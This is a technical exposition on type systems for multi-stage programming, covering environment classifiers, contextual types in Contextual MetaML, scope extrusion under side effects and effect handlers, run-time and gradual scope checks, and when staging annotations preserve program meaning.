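In the failing program, Γ contains x with the label α when the checker reaches `⟨x⟩^α`, so neither the closing rule nor the rule for `run` applies. The code `⟨fun x → x⟩^α` passes because x is no longer in Γ once the checker has finished with the function. The code that `spow 3` returns passes for the same reason. A variable of the present stage, such as `spow`, does not have the label, so `run (spow 3)` needs no boxes or lists of closed variables.

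Closedness is now relative to a label. While a generator is still building a function labelled α, whose parameter x has no value yet, it can build and run a separate fragment such as `⟨1 + 2⟩^β`. Because x has the label α in Γ, it does not stop the checker from treating code labelled β as closed. The labels do not distinguish individual variables, though. If a generator binds both x and y under α, code of type `⟨int⟩^α` may use either of them. Refined environment classifiers, a later design, give each variable's scope its own label, which matters once a generator has mutable state.

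Calcagno and colleagues found that a compiler cannot always infer types in the full system, because some programs have no single most general type. They identified a smaller system in which inference works and labels never appear in the program text. The programmer writes `close e` to mark code as runnable, and the checker works out the labels. Calcagno and colleagues implemented the scheme in MetaOCaml, and MetaOCaml's existing test programs passed without changes.

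MetaOCaml later gave up classifiers. *ANN* (Kiselyov, posting as oleg, 2013), the release announcement for version N101, explains that classifiers had kept variables in scope only for generators without side effects. A run-time check introduced in the previous version covers all generators. MetaOCaml now accepts the failing program and raises an exception when the generator tries to run ⟨x⟩. If a generator finishes, its output is still well-typed and uses only variables that are in scope, but a programmer may not learn of a mistake until a particular input triggers it. The announcement also describes a library type, `closed_code`, much like the one in Idealized MetaML, except that a run-time check decides whether a piece of code is closed.

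### Listing the names in the type

A contextual type lists each free variable the code may use, along with its type. In the notation of Yin, Murawski and Ong (2026), in *Contextual MetaML*, the type

```
□(x : int ⊢ int)
```

belongs to code that uses x, a whole number, and yields a whole number. The code `x * x` qualifies, and so does the constant 1, because code need not use every name on the list. The code `x + y` does not qualify, because y is missing from the list. Researchers developed the idea over several years. Slides for *A lexically scoped type system for multi-stage languages* trace the notation to work published between 2005 and 2008.

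Contextual types in Hu and Pientka's *Layered Modal Type Theories* (2023) track the free variables of code that programs generate and manipulate. Yin and colleagues describe the basic theory as having two layers. Programs in the lower layer contain no code types, and programs in the upper layer can handle code from the lower one. Separating the layers keeps the theory manageable but rules out code that itself builds code. The theory gives a strong safety guarantee but lacks general recursion and mutable variables, which most practical languages have.

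Contextual MetaML adds both. Its two operations for handling code are `box` and `letbox`. Here `box M` turns the expression M into code, much like a quotation, and `letbox u = c in M` takes the code c apart so that M can use its contents under the name u. Wherever u appears, the program must supply a value for each name on the list in c's type:

```
let c = box (x * x) in            c : □(x : int ⊢ int)
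letbox u = c in u[x := 5]         gives 25
```

(Yin and colleagues write the supplied values as a superscript on u.)

The x in the first line belongs to the boxed code, so no variable x needs to be in scope. The type of c includes the type of x. The second line runs this open code safely because it supplies a value for x. The checker rejects a program that supplies nothing for x or supplies a string.

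`letbox` serves as both `run` and splice. If u appears outside any box, as above, the code runs. If u appears inside one, as in `letbox u = c in box (1 + u)`, the code becomes part of a larger fragment, here `1 + x * x`. Writing u alone, as in this example, keeps the name x. A program can also rename x, so `box (u[x := z] + 1)` gives code that uses z instead.

This power generator, adapted from Yin and colleagues, stores open code in a mutable variable, `acc`:

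```
let stored_power n =
  let acc = ref (box 1) in
  for step = 1 to n do
    acc := (letbox old = !acc in box (old * x))
  done;
  letbox body = !acc in fun x → body
```

Here `ref` creates the mutable variable, `!acc` reads it, and `:=` replaces its contents. Everything the program stores there has type □(x : int ⊢ int). For n = 3, the contents go from `1` to `1 * x`, then `1 * x * x`, then `1 * x * x * x`. No function binding x exists until the last line creates one. That function's argument supplies the x in the stored code.

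Yin and colleagues prove type soundness for Contextual MetaML and say it is the first language with this guarantee that lets programs store and run open code. They also develop a mathematical model for comparing what programs do and use it to conclude that this generator is equivalent to the ordinary power function, which type safety alone would not establish.

Their paper compares eleven type systems for staged languages:

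| Type system | Has mutable state | Can store open code | Can run open code | Type-safe | Allows code within code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaML | no | n/a | no | yes | yes |
| Closed Types for MetaML | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Refined environment classifiers | yes | only within the variable's scope | no | yes | no |
| MetaOCaml | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Template Haskell | no | n/a | no | only after checking the output | no |
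| Typed Template Haskell | no | n/a | no | yes | no |
| MacoCaml | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Mœbius | no | n/a | yes | no | yes |
| Layered modal type theory | no | n/a | yes | yes | no |
| n-layered modal type theory | no | n/a | yes | yes | yes |
| Contextual MetaML | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

Closed Types for MetaML describes a system that lets programs store or run only closed code, and Mœbius is another language based on contextual types. In the table, MetaOCaml's "Yes" under running open code means only that the type checker accepts the program. MetaOCaml then stops it with an exception, which is why Yin and colleagues do not count the language as type-safe.

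Contextual MetaML is the only system in the table with the first four properties, though its designers chose the properties to compare. It excludes nested code, such as ⟨⟨5⟩⟩, to keep the proofs simpler. The table leaves out Murase and Igarashi's system, which refines classifiers and allows mutable state, `run` and nested code together. Murase and Igarashi describe contextual types and MetaML-style quotation as complementary. In MetaML style, code can mention a variable that a surrounding function binds, as in ⟨fun x → $(f ⟨x⟩)⟩. With contextual types, the list in the type binds the variable. Contextual types are therefore easier to combine with features such as mutable state, but the programmer has to supply the variables explicitly.

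### Using present values in later code

Not every name from outside a quotation is a problem. The power generator can save multiplications by squaring, as in this version, adapted from Murase and Igarashi:

```
let sqr y = y * y in
let spow n =
  ⟨fun x → $(let rec loop m =
               if m == 1 then ⟨x⟩
               else if m == 0 then ⟨1⟩
               else if m % 2 == 1 then ⟨x * $(loop (m-1))⟩
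               else ⟨sqr $(loop (m/2))⟩
             in loop n)⟩
```

An even exponent halves and an odd one goes down by one, so for n = 10 the generator passes through 10, 5, 4, 2 and 1:

```
loop 1   =  ⟨x⟩
loop 2   =  ⟨sqr x⟩
loop 4   =  ⟨sqr (sqr x)⟩
loop 5   =  ⟨x * sqr (sqr x)⟩
loop 10  =  ⟨sqr (x * sqr (sqr x))⟩
```

The generated function performs four multiplications instead of the nine in x * x * … * x. For x = 2, the intermediate results are 4, 16 and 32, and the answer is 1,024.

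In the generated code, `fun x → …` binds x, but `sqr` is defined in the stage that built the code. Using `sqr` this way is called cross-stage persistence, and the variable rule allows it because the program binds `sqr` at level 0 and uses it at level 1. Running the code is safe because `sqr` already has a value, whereas x in `run ⟨x⟩` does not.

Languages implement persistence in several ways. In MetaML's original method, the generator keeps the value in memory and puts its address in the generated code. Murase and Igarashi's language keeps the variable's name in the code and looks it up when the code runs, which is more restrictive. MetaML accepts `fun a → ⟨a⟩`, which returns code containing the value of `a`, but their checker rejects it because the name would leave its scope before it was looked up. Their checker accepts `fun a → run ⟨a⟩`, which looks up the name while it is still in scope.

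The method matters most when a generator saves code for later, because a program that runs later can't use an address in the generator's memory. The generator can write a number into the code as a literal, and the code can refer to a library function by name if the library will still be available. Functions defined inside the generator, like `sqr`, are harder to save, as are mutable variables, whose contents may change after the code is saved.

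Murase and Igarashi prove that if the type of a piece of code shows that it depends on nothing beyond the top-level scope, then the saved code is a well-typed program by itself. The squaring generator does not meet this condition, because its type records a dependence on the scope of `sqr`. Its output can run wherever `sqr` is in scope, but the theorem does not cover saving it. The remedy is to generate the definition too:

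```
⟨let sqr = (fun y → y * y) in fun x → $(…)⟩
```

The function `sqr` now belongs to the same stage as the code that calls it, and the saved program is complete.

MetaOCaml accepts the squaring generator unchanged. Typed Template Haskell has a stricter rule for persistence and accepts the generator only if `sqr` is a top-level definition in another module. Scala 3 similarly allows a local variable to be used only at its own level. To use its value at a later level, the programmer must explicitly convert it to code, which requires a conversion for the value's type.

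### A type for code that does not exist yet

So far the types in this section have described code that a generator builds. But a contextual type makes no mention of how the code came about, so someone can write the type first and look for code to fit it later. For example:

```
□(invoice : int → int, count : int ⊢ int)
```

A type can describe code that may call a function `invoice`, which returns the amount of the invoice with a given number, and may use the number `count`. The type can also require the code to return a whole number. Code that adds up all the invoice amounts would fit this type, as would `invoice 1 + invoice 2`. Code that calls a function `pay` would not fit, because the type doesn't include `pay`, and neither would code that returns the text "done", because that isn't a whole number.

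The program that runs the code supplies the actual `invoice` and `count`, as it supplied 5 for x earlier, so it can test the code with a harmless stand-in for `invoice` before using the real function. Many different pieces of code fit the type, including the constant 0, but the type specifies exactly which outside names the code may use and what type of result it must return. The same information defines a typed hole, a gap in a program that a person or a language model can fill.

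## Side effects in the generator and variables that escape their scope

The guarantee for staged programs depends on how code leaves a splice. While a generator builds the body of `fun x → …`, it can pass ⟨x⟩ around freely. Without side effects, ⟨x⟩ can leave the splice only as part of the splice's result, which goes into the function body, where x is bound. A side effect is anything an expression does besides returning a value, such as changing a mutable variable or raising an exception, and it can carry ⟨x⟩ out of the splice separately from the result.

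### How a variable escapes

This short program, adapted from Murase and Igarashi, breaks the guarantee:

```
let r = ref ⟨1⟩ in
let f = ⟨fun x → $(r := ⟨x⟩; ⟨x⟩)⟩ in
!r
```

Line 1 creates a mutable cell that holds the code ⟨1⟩. On line 2 the generator starts to build a function, picks a fresh name such as x1 for its argument and enters the splice. The splice stores ⟨x1⟩ in the cell and returns ⟨x1⟩ as the body of the function. The finished function, ⟨fun x1 → x1⟩, is fine, but the cell still holds ⟨x1⟩, and line 3 returns it. The variable x1 has escaped the function that binds it, which is called scope extrusion, and running the returned code gives an undefined-variable error.

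The typing rules with levels accept the program. The variable x has type int at level 1, so ⟨x⟩ has type ⟨int⟩, the type of the cell's contents. The soundness proof fails when the generator finishes the function. Until then, x is in Γ, the list of variables in scope, and ⟨x⟩ is legitimate open code. Afterwards, x is no longer in Γ, but the cell still contains ⟨x⟩.

A rule against letting open code leave its scope at all would be too strict, because the code may come back. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Handling Scope Checks*, show this with effect handlers, which generalise exception handlers. Raising an exception abandons a computation. Performing an effect only suspends it, and the handler receives a value along with the suspended remainder of the computation, which it can drop or resume. In this example the effect has the name Extrude, and `rest` is the suspended remainder:

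```
try ⟨let x = 3 in $(perform (Extrude ⟨x⟩))⟩
with Extrude y, rest → ⟨$y + 1⟩
```

The handler drops `rest`, which contained the binder `let x = 3`, so the result is ⟨x + 1⟩ with x undefined. If the handler's body is `continue rest ⟨$y + 1⟩` instead, the generator resumes inside the `let` and produces ⟨let x = 3 in x + 1⟩. Both versions build x + 1 outside the scope of x, but only the one that drops `rest` produces code with an undefined variable.

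### Why generators use effects

Programmers could avoid the problem by writing generators without effects, but they would lose a convenient way to produce fast code. The main example of Lee and colleagues is a generator for matrix multiplication. Its simplest version produces three nested loops:

```
for i = 0 to n-1 do
  for k = 0 to n-1 do
    for j = 0 to n-1 do
      c[i][j] ← c[i][j] + a[i][k] * b[k][j]
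```

The value a[i][k] does not change while j runs through the innermost loop. For matrices with 100 rows and columns, this code looks it up a million times when ten thousand would do. It is better to look it up once, just outside the innermost loop:

```
for i = 0 to n-1 do
  for k = 0 to n-1 do
    let y = a[i][k] in
    for j = 0 to n-1 do
      c[i][j] ← c[i][j] + y * b[k][j]
```

A splice inserts its result where the splice appears, so when the generator reaches a[i][k] while building the innermost line, it cannot add a line further out. Without effects, the programmer has to restructure the generator for every such improvement to the output, in this case so that it handles a[i][k] before it starts on the j loop.

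Effects let the programmer move a[i][k] out of the j loop without restructuring the generator. The programmer replaces a[i][k] in the innermost line with `genlet k ⟨a[i][k]⟩`, which requests a `let` just inside the k loop. The call performs an effect, so the generator suspends its work on the innermost line. Each loop has its own handler. The j loop's handler passes the request outwards because it is for k. The k loop's handler matches the variable, starts building `let y = a[i][k] in …`, and resumes the suspended work with ⟨y⟩. The generator then finishes the innermost line using y, and the j loop ends up inside the `let`.

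It is easy to get this wrong. Suppose the programmer also writes `genlet j ⟨b[k][j]⟩`, which is harmless while the j loop is inside the k loop. Later the programmer swaps the two loops, because the new order suits the computer's memory better, and leaves the `genlet` calls alone. The request for j now puts its `let` outside the k loop:

```
for i = 0 to n-1 do
  for j = 0 to n-1 do
    let y = b[k][j] in        (k has no value here)
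    for k = 0 to n-1 do
      …
```

Naming the wrong loop in the call, as in `genlet i ⟨a[i][k]⟩`, has the same result. Neither mistake changes any types, since code for a matrix entry has type ⟨int⟩ wherever it is inserted.

People have lost time to such mistakes. Lee and colleagues cite Ofenbeck and colleagues, who in 2016 used effects to move code in a reworked version of the Scala library LMS. They got errors of the form "forward reference extends over definition of value x1620", followed by a line full of other numbered variables. The causes were simple, but a large piece of code separated each cause from its error message.

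### Checking while the generator runs

Most practical systems check for scope extrusion while the generator runs or after it finishes. Lee and colleagues give the first formal account of three such checks. They define a small staged language with effect handlers and describe each check as a different translation of that language into tree-building operations, which lets them run the same programs under all three.

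The lazy check looks for undefined variables in the finished code after generation ends. Template Haskell leaves this to the compiler, and the original MetaOCaml and LMS work similarly. The lazy check never rejects a program that produces good code, so Lee and colleagues use it as the standard for judging the other checks. However, as Ofenbeck and colleagues found, the generator keeps running after the mistake, and the error message describes the generated code instead of the generator. In some systems, an escaped variable can also end up under an unrelated binder, and the lazy check then misses it.

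The eager check, which BER MetaOCaml uses, runs each time the generator builds a piece of code. It requires every free variable in the new piece to have a binder that the generator is still working on. If the generator reads ⟨x1⟩ back from the cell r and uses it in ⟨$(!r) + 1⟩, the check raises an error at that quotation, because the generator has already finished the function that binds x1. The programmer learns which part of the generator is at fault. Kiselyov, who implemented the check in BER MetaOCaml and is a coauthor of the 2026 paper, found its overhead negligible.

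The eager check ignores suspended work, so when an effect suspends the part of the generator that is building `fun x → …`, the check treats x as unbound even if the handler is about to resume that part. The Cause-for-Concern check, which is new in the paper, mutes variables whose binders are in a suspended part and ignores them when it inspects new code. It unmutes them when the generator returns to a part of its work that no effect has suspended. By then nothing can restore the binders, so any variable still without one is a real error.

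Lee and colleagues compare the checks on a set of tiny generators. In the first five, a generator that is building a function passes the function's variable x to a handler outside the function:

| What happens to ⟨x⟩ | Output | Lazy | Eager | Cause-for-Concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The generator uses it outside the function | `x + 1`, x undefined | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| The handler throws it away and returns ⟨0⟩ | `0` | accepts | accepts | accepts |
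| The handler sends it back unchanged | `fun x → x` | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| The handler adds 0 and sends it back | `fun x → x + 0` | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| The generator builds it into another function, then throws that away | `1` | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| The variable's binder is outside the handler, so it never escapes | no undefined variables | accepts | accepts | accepts |

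Only the program in the first row produces bad code. Under a strict definition that counts any stray free variable as extrusion, the eager check misses the cases where the handler discards ⟨x⟩ or sends it back unchanged. Missing these cases is desirable because the output is fine.

The eager check's wrong rejections matter more. Adding 0 before sending ⟨x⟩ back turns an accepted program into a rejected one, because the addition builds a new piece of code while the binder of x is suspended. A programmer would have to know how the check works internally to predict this. Kiselyov had not seen such false alarms in practice when he described the eager check in 2014, but the 2026 paper constructs a plausible one from the matrix generator. Some processors have an instruction that multiplies and adds in one step, which is faster but can change the rounding. The programmer wants to choose between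 that instruction and ordinary arithmetic without editing the generator. The innermost line therefore performs an effect, and a handler around the whole generator decides which code to build. When the handler builds ⟨$x + $y * $z⟩, all three loops are suspended, so the eager check wrongly reports i, j and k as escaped, while the Cause-for-Concern check accepts the program.

The Cause-for-Concern check still wrongly rejects the generator that builds a bad function and discards it. But Lee and colleagues prove that if the check raises an error about a piece of code, every larger piece that the generator could have gone on to build from it would also have had a variable out of scope, so discarding that code was the only safe option. They also prove that the check catches every program whose output would contain an escaped variable. None of the three checks detects every case where two binders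 in the generated code end up with the same variable. Such duplicates can arise only in languages that let a handler resume the same suspended work more than once, which OCaml does not.

### Catching the escape with types

A type system can reject the bad programs before any generator runs. Calcagno, Moggi and their coauthors took the most direct route from 2000 onwards, extending the idea of a separate type for closed code to mutable cells. A cell may hold closed code only. The assignment r := ⟨x⟩ is then an error, because ⟨x⟩ is open. This rule is safe but rules out many useful generators. Murase and Igarashi give a version of the power generator that builds the product in a cell, shown here with a loop:

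```
let spow n =
  ⟨fun x → $(let r = ref ⟨1⟩ in
             for step = 1 to n do r := ⟨x * $(!r)⟩ done;
             !r)⟩
```

This generator, like the one Yin and colleagues write with contextual types, stores open code in a mutable cell. The splice creates the cell and returns its final contents to the body of the function, so no variable escapes its scope. The generator still does not type-check with closed types.

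Refined environment classifiers, which Kiselyov and colleagues introduced in 2016, give each function in generated code a scope with its own label, and the type checker records which scopes are nested inside which. Code from an outer scope may be used in an inner one, because the outer variables are still available there, but code from an inner scope may not be used in an outer one.

In the following version of the first program, the label `top` stands for the outermost scope, where no local variables exist, and δ (the Greek letter delta) stands for the scope that x opens:

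```
let r : ⟨int⟩^top ref = ref ⟨1⟩ in
let f = ⟨fun x → $(r := ⟨x⟩; ⟨x⟩)⟩ in       x opens scope δ
!r
```

The cell has type `⟨int⟩^top ref`, so it can hold only code that makes sense outside every function. The assignment on line 2 needs a value of type `⟨int⟩^top`, but ⟨x⟩ has type `⟨int⟩^δ`. Code can't move from δ out to `top`, so the checker reports an error at the assignment. The programmer can't fix this by giving r the type `⟨int⟩^δ ref`, because the scope δ does not exist on line 1. The generator that builds its product in a cell creates that cell inside the scope of x, so the cell can have type `⟨int⟩^δ ref` and every assignment type-checks.

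Lee and colleagues added refined classifiers to their small language and proved that well-typed generators always produce code without undefined variables. Of the six programs in the table, the type checker accepts only the last. It rejects the three in which the handler discards ⟨x⟩, sends it back unchanged or adds 0 first, even though all three produce good code, because the check depends on the variable passed to the handler and not on what the handler does with it.

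### Nested quotations and reusable generators

Earlier systems with refined classifiers covered two levels at most, and the one that Lee and colleagues formalised has neither run nor cross-stage persistence. Murase and Igarashi extend the approach to any number of levels and add both features. The extra levels need more than a longer list of rules, because a variable can hide inside a nested quotation:

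```
let r = ref ⟨1⟩ in
let f = ⟨⟨fun x → $$(r := ⟨let y = ⟨x⟩ in 10⟩; ⟨⟨x⟩⟩)⟩⟩ in
!r
```

The double splice, $$, goes back two levels to the present stage. The code stored in r evaluates to 10, so its type is ⟨int⟩, and a label on the outer quotation need not include the scope of x. Yet the code contains x, and the program returns that code after the binder of x is gone.

Murase and Igarashi's checker solves this by recording which scopes' labels a quotation may carry at each point in the program, as well as whose variables a scope can use. If the outer quotation has the label `top`, the checker rejects the program because the inner ⟨x⟩ can't have the label δ, which is not visible from `top`. If the programmer relabels the outer quotation so that δ becomes visible, the checker still rejects the program, because the quotation's type changes and the cell no longer accepts it.

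Practical generators also need labels that stand for scopes to be chosen later. Suppose the programmer moves the `loop` function of the power generator to the top of the file so that other generators can use it. It now has to accept ⟨x⟩ as an argument, but the scope of x doesn't exist where `loop` is defined. In Murase and Igarashi's system, `loop` can have a type that lets it take a number and a piece of code from any scope δ the caller chooses, and return code for δ. Kiselyov and colleagues had described this idea in 2016 without working it out formally.

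Such a type brings scope extrusion back if it is used carelessly. If a cell has the type "for any δ, a cell of code from δ", a generator can write ⟨x⟩ to it by choosing the scope of x as δ, then read it back by choosing `top`. Murase and Igarashi therefore allow these types only on functions and quotations, so a newly created cell cannot have one.

Murase and Igarashi's soundness theorem concerns an interpreter that takes a program and a limit on the number of steps. The interpreter can return a value, run out of steps or fail with an error such as an undefined variable. For a well-typed program it never fails, whatever the limit, and any value it returns has the right type. The hardest step in the proof deals with the moment when the generator finishes a function. Until then, the interpreter keeps the argument's fresh name on a global list of reserved names. The new function then binds that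 name instead. Murase and Igarashi carried out the proofs in Rocq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal proof.

### Leaving some scopes unknown

In a gradually typed language, a programmer can leave some types unspecified, and the language checks those parts as the program runs. Programmers usually use this to turn a loosely written script into a typed program a little at a time. *Taming Scope Extrusion in Gradual Imperative Metaprogramming* (Chen, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the labels of refined classifiers. Programmers can leave types unspecified only in the generator, and the generated code is always fully typed.

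The unknown label is ★. If the cell r has the type `⟨int⟩^★ ref`, the type checker accepts the program that stores ⟨x⟩ in it, because ★ is compatible with every label. The language then enforces the scopes during generation:

1. Line 1 creates the cell with ⟨1⟩, which has the label `top`. Because the programmer declared the label as unknown, the language puts a wrapper around the cell that remembers `top`.
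2. When the generator starts on `fun x → …`, it creates a unique identifier, δ1, for this scope.
3. The code ⟨x⟩ gets a tag with the identifier δ1 when the language converts its label to ★.
4. The assignment reaches the wrapper, which compares δ1 with `top`. Code from δ1 cannot go out to `top`, so the generator stops with an error.

The gradual system reports the error earlier than BER MetaOCaml's eager check, which allows the assignment and raises an error only when the generator uses the stored code. Writing ★ delays the scope rule but doesn't relax it, so the gradual system also stops harmless generators, such as one that stores ⟨x⟩ in the cell and replaces it with ⟨0⟩ before anything reads it.

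Chen and colleagues prove that generators in their language never produce code with an undefined variable, and they say it is the first gradual metaprogramming language with mutable cells to have this property. As in other gradual languages, a program that passes the type checker may still stop with an error.

### Weighing the two approaches

With a run-time check, a type-safe language may still stop with an error while generating code. Lee and colleagues point out that the type-safety theorem alone then guarantees little, because a language that reported an error for every program would satisfy it. The main guarantees come from separate proofs about what a check catches and what it lets through.

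As with type errors in generated code, a late error report does less harm in MacoCaml, where the programmer sees it during compilation, than in MetaOCaml, where the generator may run while someone is using the program. In both languages, the error appears only for inputs that trigger the mistake. The first test would reveal the swapped loops in the matrix generator. If a generator is part of a library, the person who sees the error may not be the person who wrote the generator.

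Static systems avoid all of this, but programmers have been slow to adopt them. Lee and colleagues list the few that people have used for realistic programs. Mint, an early one, forbids moving code past any binder. StagedHaskell permits it, but its types grow complicated and its error messages can be incomprehensible. Contextual Squid relied on parts of the Scala compiler that Scala 3 no longer exposes, and some of its users found the contextual types too much of a burden. Users have tended to prefer simpler, less safe systems.

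Some of the static systems' strictness comes from particular designs. Refined classifiers look very restrictive in the table of tiny generators, where Lee and colleagues tested a simplified version of a 2024 system by Isoda and colleagues. The full system has more flexible rules for handlers, so generators can insert `let` as the matrix example does. Chen and colleagues found that the 2016 system rejects a program that uses a function returning code for an outer scope where the generator needs code for an inner scope, which is always safe. The 2016 system allows this for code but not for functions that return code. They suggest this is probably because it also has to infer types. Their own fully static language accepts the program but does not infer types for the generator, so programmers have to write more of the types themselves.

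For generators that run during compilation, the Cause-for-Concern check seems the better choice today, because it needs no annotations and its false alarms are rare and predictable. The case for types is stronger when a generator runs while people are using the program or ships in a library. Murase and Igarashi's checker is available as a web demo and Chen and colleagues' language as a prototype interpreter, so it is too early to know whether programmers will find them easier to use than the earlier systems they rejected.

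## What a well-typed generator does not guarantee

Suppose a programmer mistypes one character of the power generator, so that its base case is ⟨0⟩ instead of ⟨1⟩:

```
let spow n =
  ⟨fun x → $(let rec loop m =
               if m == 0 then ⟨0⟩
               else ⟨x * $(loop (m-1))⟩
             in loop n)⟩
```

The type checker rejected ⟨true⟩ in the same place because bool is not int. It accepts ⟨0⟩ because 0 and 1 both have type int, so the generator still has the type int → ⟨int → int⟩. For n = 3 it produces `fun x → x * (x * (x * 0))`, which, like every other function it can generate, returns 0 for every x. The soundness theorem still holds for this generator, since all its output is well-typed.

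### What the code type leaves open

An ordinary code type records what kind of value the code yields. It does not record which value, or whether the code yields one at all. The following quotation can also have the type ⟨int → int⟩:

```
⟨fun x → let rec spin y = spin y in spin x⟩
```

A generator can return this code immediately, because a quotation does not evaluate its contents. The generated function then runs forever on any argument.

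Code types do not limit the size of the output either. Kiselyov and Yallop, in *let (rec) insertion without effects, lights or magic*, use a generator for sequences in which each number is the sum of the previous two, starting from x and y:

```
let gib n =
  ⟨fun x → fun y →
     $(let rec loop m =
         if m == 0 then ⟨x⟩
         else if m == 1 then ⟨y⟩
         else ⟨$(loop (m-1)) + $(loop (m-2))⟩
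       in loop n)⟩
```

For n = 5 the body of the generated function is `(((y + x) + y) + (y + x)) + ((y + x) + y)`. It has seven additions and computes y + x three times. The repetition grows quickly, and for n = 30 the output contains more than 1.3 million additions. Let-insertion, which the matrix generator used to move a lookup out of a loop, solves this too. Kiselyov and Yallop label each request for a `let` with a number, here the position in the sequence, and requests with the same label share one `let`. Apart from two lines that only rename x and y, the output becomes:

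```
let v = y + x in let w = v + y in let t = w + v in t + w
```

That is four additions for n = 5 and 29 for n = 30. Both generators have the type int → ⟨int → int → int⟩.

The type also leaves out side effects. The code ⟨fun x → (delete "invoices.csv"; x)⟩ has type ⟨int → int⟩ in an ML-style language, although running the function deletes a file. Recording such effects requires types that track effects or capabilities. The generator itself can also have effects. It might write to a file and then return ordinary code, and in a compile-time system the write happens on the computer of whoever compiles the program.

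Xie and colleagues prove that a MacoCaml program that passes the checks never needs the compiler's memory after compilation. In their example, a macro increments a counter during compilation to produce fresh numbers. If the macro returned ⟨!counter⟩, the finished program would try to read the counter from the compiler's memory, which no longer exists. MacoCaml rejects that macro because it uses a compile-time variable in run-time code. The theorem does not limit what a macro does to its own state during compilation.

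### Comparing generated code with the plain program

The most general results about meaning compare a staged program with its unstaged counterpart. To get the counterpart, delete the quotation marks, the splices and any use of `run`, and replace each code type ⟨t⟩ with t. This is called stage erasure. Erasing the correct version of `spow` gives:

```
let power n =
  fun x → (let rec loop m =
             if m == 0 then 1
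             else x * loop (m-1)
           in loop n)
```

Programmers often write the plain version first and add annotations to make it faster. They would like the generated code to do exactly what the plain program does. For `spow 3` it does, but annotations can also change a program's behaviour without causing a type error. Most of these languages evaluate a function's argument once, before the call. Spliced code instead runs wherever the generator puts it, as many times as it appears. Tan and Wei (2026), in *When Do Staging Annotations Preserve Semantics?*, give two small examples, where `forever ()` is a call that never returns:

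| Generator | Call | Generated code | Plain program |
|---|---|---|---|
| `twice c = ⟨$c + $c⟩` | `twice ⟨print "Hello"; 42⟩` | prints Hello twice, returns 84 | prints Hello once, returns 84 |
| `first c d = c` | `first ⟨42⟩ ⟨forever ()⟩` | returns 42 | never finishes |

Their main example is a power function that accumulates its product in a mutable cell. With annotations added in the obvious places, it looks like this:

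```
let rec power' n x res =
  if n == 0 then ⟨!($res)⟩
  else ⟨$res := $x * !($res); $(power' (n-1) x res)⟩

let spow n = ⟨fun x → $(power' n ⟨x⟩ ⟨ref 1⟩)⟩
```

The programmer intended `ref 1` to create one cell, but the generator copies that code into every place that mentions `res`. For n = 2 the result is:

```
fun x →
  (ref 1) := x * !(ref 1);
  (ref 1) := x * !(ref 1);
  !(ref 1)
```

Each `ref 1` creates a new cell. The products go into cells that nothing reads, and the last line reads a new cell that contains 1. The function therefore returns 1 for every x, even though the plain program is correct and the staged one passes the type checker. Creating the cell in a `let` inside the generated function fixes this, but the programmer has to notice the problem.

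### When erasure preserves meaning

Tan and Wei design two small languages that insert every such `let` automatically. Their programmers do not write quotations. They mark the operations that belong to the later stage, and the language builds the code. When the generator reaches a marked operation, the language adds a `let` for it to the function body under construction and gives the generator only the new name. The generator can copy or discard the name freely, because the operation itself stays in the output exactly once, in its original order. For example, a function that adds 1 and then 2 to its argument becomes `fun x → let x0 = x + 1 in let x1 = x0 + 2 in x1`. The power function for n = 2, with the extra names left out, becomes:

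```
fun x →
  let res = ref 1 in
  res := x * !res;
  res := x * !res;
  !res
```

The type system has one code type for names, which can be used freely, and another for finished code. Finished code may print or run forever, so the language does not allow a variable to hold it. The checker also rejects a program that builds code for `print "Hello"` and then returns the plain number 42, because the `let` containing the print would have no surrounding code to go into, and dropping it would change the program's behaviour.

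If a well-typed staged program finishes generating code, the theorem guarantees that the code is contextually equivalent to the erased program. This means that replacing one with the other inside any larger plain program never changes whether the larger program finishes. The two must also give the same result, because the larger program could test the result and loop forever if it is wrong. The proof shows that each step of generation preserves this equivalence. Tan and Wei checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean, in about 22,000 lines for the two languages.

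The theorem covers two languages, each with only two stages and a `run` that works only on closed code. It applies only when generation finishes, so it does not cover the original `spow (-1)`, which never produces any code. The plain `power (-1)`, by contrast, immediately returns a function that loops only when called.

The strictest condition concerns mutable state, which only the second language has. Generated code may create and change cells, but the generator may not. Tan and Wei show why with this program, in which `lift` turns a value into code:

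```
let r = ref 0 in
let inc = lift (fun y → r := !r + 1; y) in
lift (!r)
```

The plain program defines `inc`, which adds 1 to `r`, but never calls it, so the program returns 0. The generator has to run the body of `inc` to turn the function into code, which adds 1 to `r`, so the generated code returns 1. Conditionals cause the same problem because the generator builds both branches, while the plain program runs only one. An assignment made while building the first branch is still in effect when the generator builds the second.

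This condition excludes the generators in the previous section that build up code in a cell, even though their output is correct. Tan and Wei leave open how to allow harmless uses of state in the generator. They suggest, as one possibility, tracking which cells each part of a program can reach, as some recent type systems do.

According to Tan and Wei, Yang proposed this property in 2000 and proved it for languages that evaluate arguments only when needed. Inoue and Taha later developed proof methods for languages that evaluate arguments before calling the function, but each program needed its own proof. Tan and Wei claim that theirs is the first typed language of this kind with a machine-checked proof covering every well-typed program. Wong and colleagues independently proved a similar theorem at about the same time, for a language without mutable state or programs that run forever.

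MetaOCaml leaves let-insertion to the programmer, who can request it with `genlet`. Tan and Wei would make the meaning-preserving behaviour the default and require programmers to opt out explicitly to drop or duplicate a computation, much as Rust requires them to mark unsafe code. This seems a sensible default for generators whose purpose is speed.

Even this theorem does not rule out the mistake at the start of this section. Erasing the faulty `spow` gives a plain power function with the base case 0, which also returns 0 for every x, so the generated code matches its reference program even though both are wrong. The theorem is still useful because it reduces the question to whether the plain program is correct, which a programmer can test or prove without thinking about stages. But it requires a plain program to compare with, and a macro that reads a data type's declaration and produces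 new definitions from it does not have an obvious one.

### Where working languages fall short of the theorem

Soundness proofs concern small formal languages, and real compilers have many more features. In Haskell, type classes cause problems for staging. The constraint `Num a` means that the type a supports arithmetic. The compiler implements it by passing a hidden argument called a dictionary, which contains a's versions of addition, multiplication and so on. Pickering and colleagues give this example, where `Code a` is Haskell's name for ⟨a⟩:

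```
power :: Num a ⇒ Int → Code a → Code a
power 0 c = ⟨1⟩
power k c = ⟨$c * $(power (k-1) c)⟩

power5 :: Num a ⇒ a → a
power5 n = $(power 5 ⟨n⟩)
```

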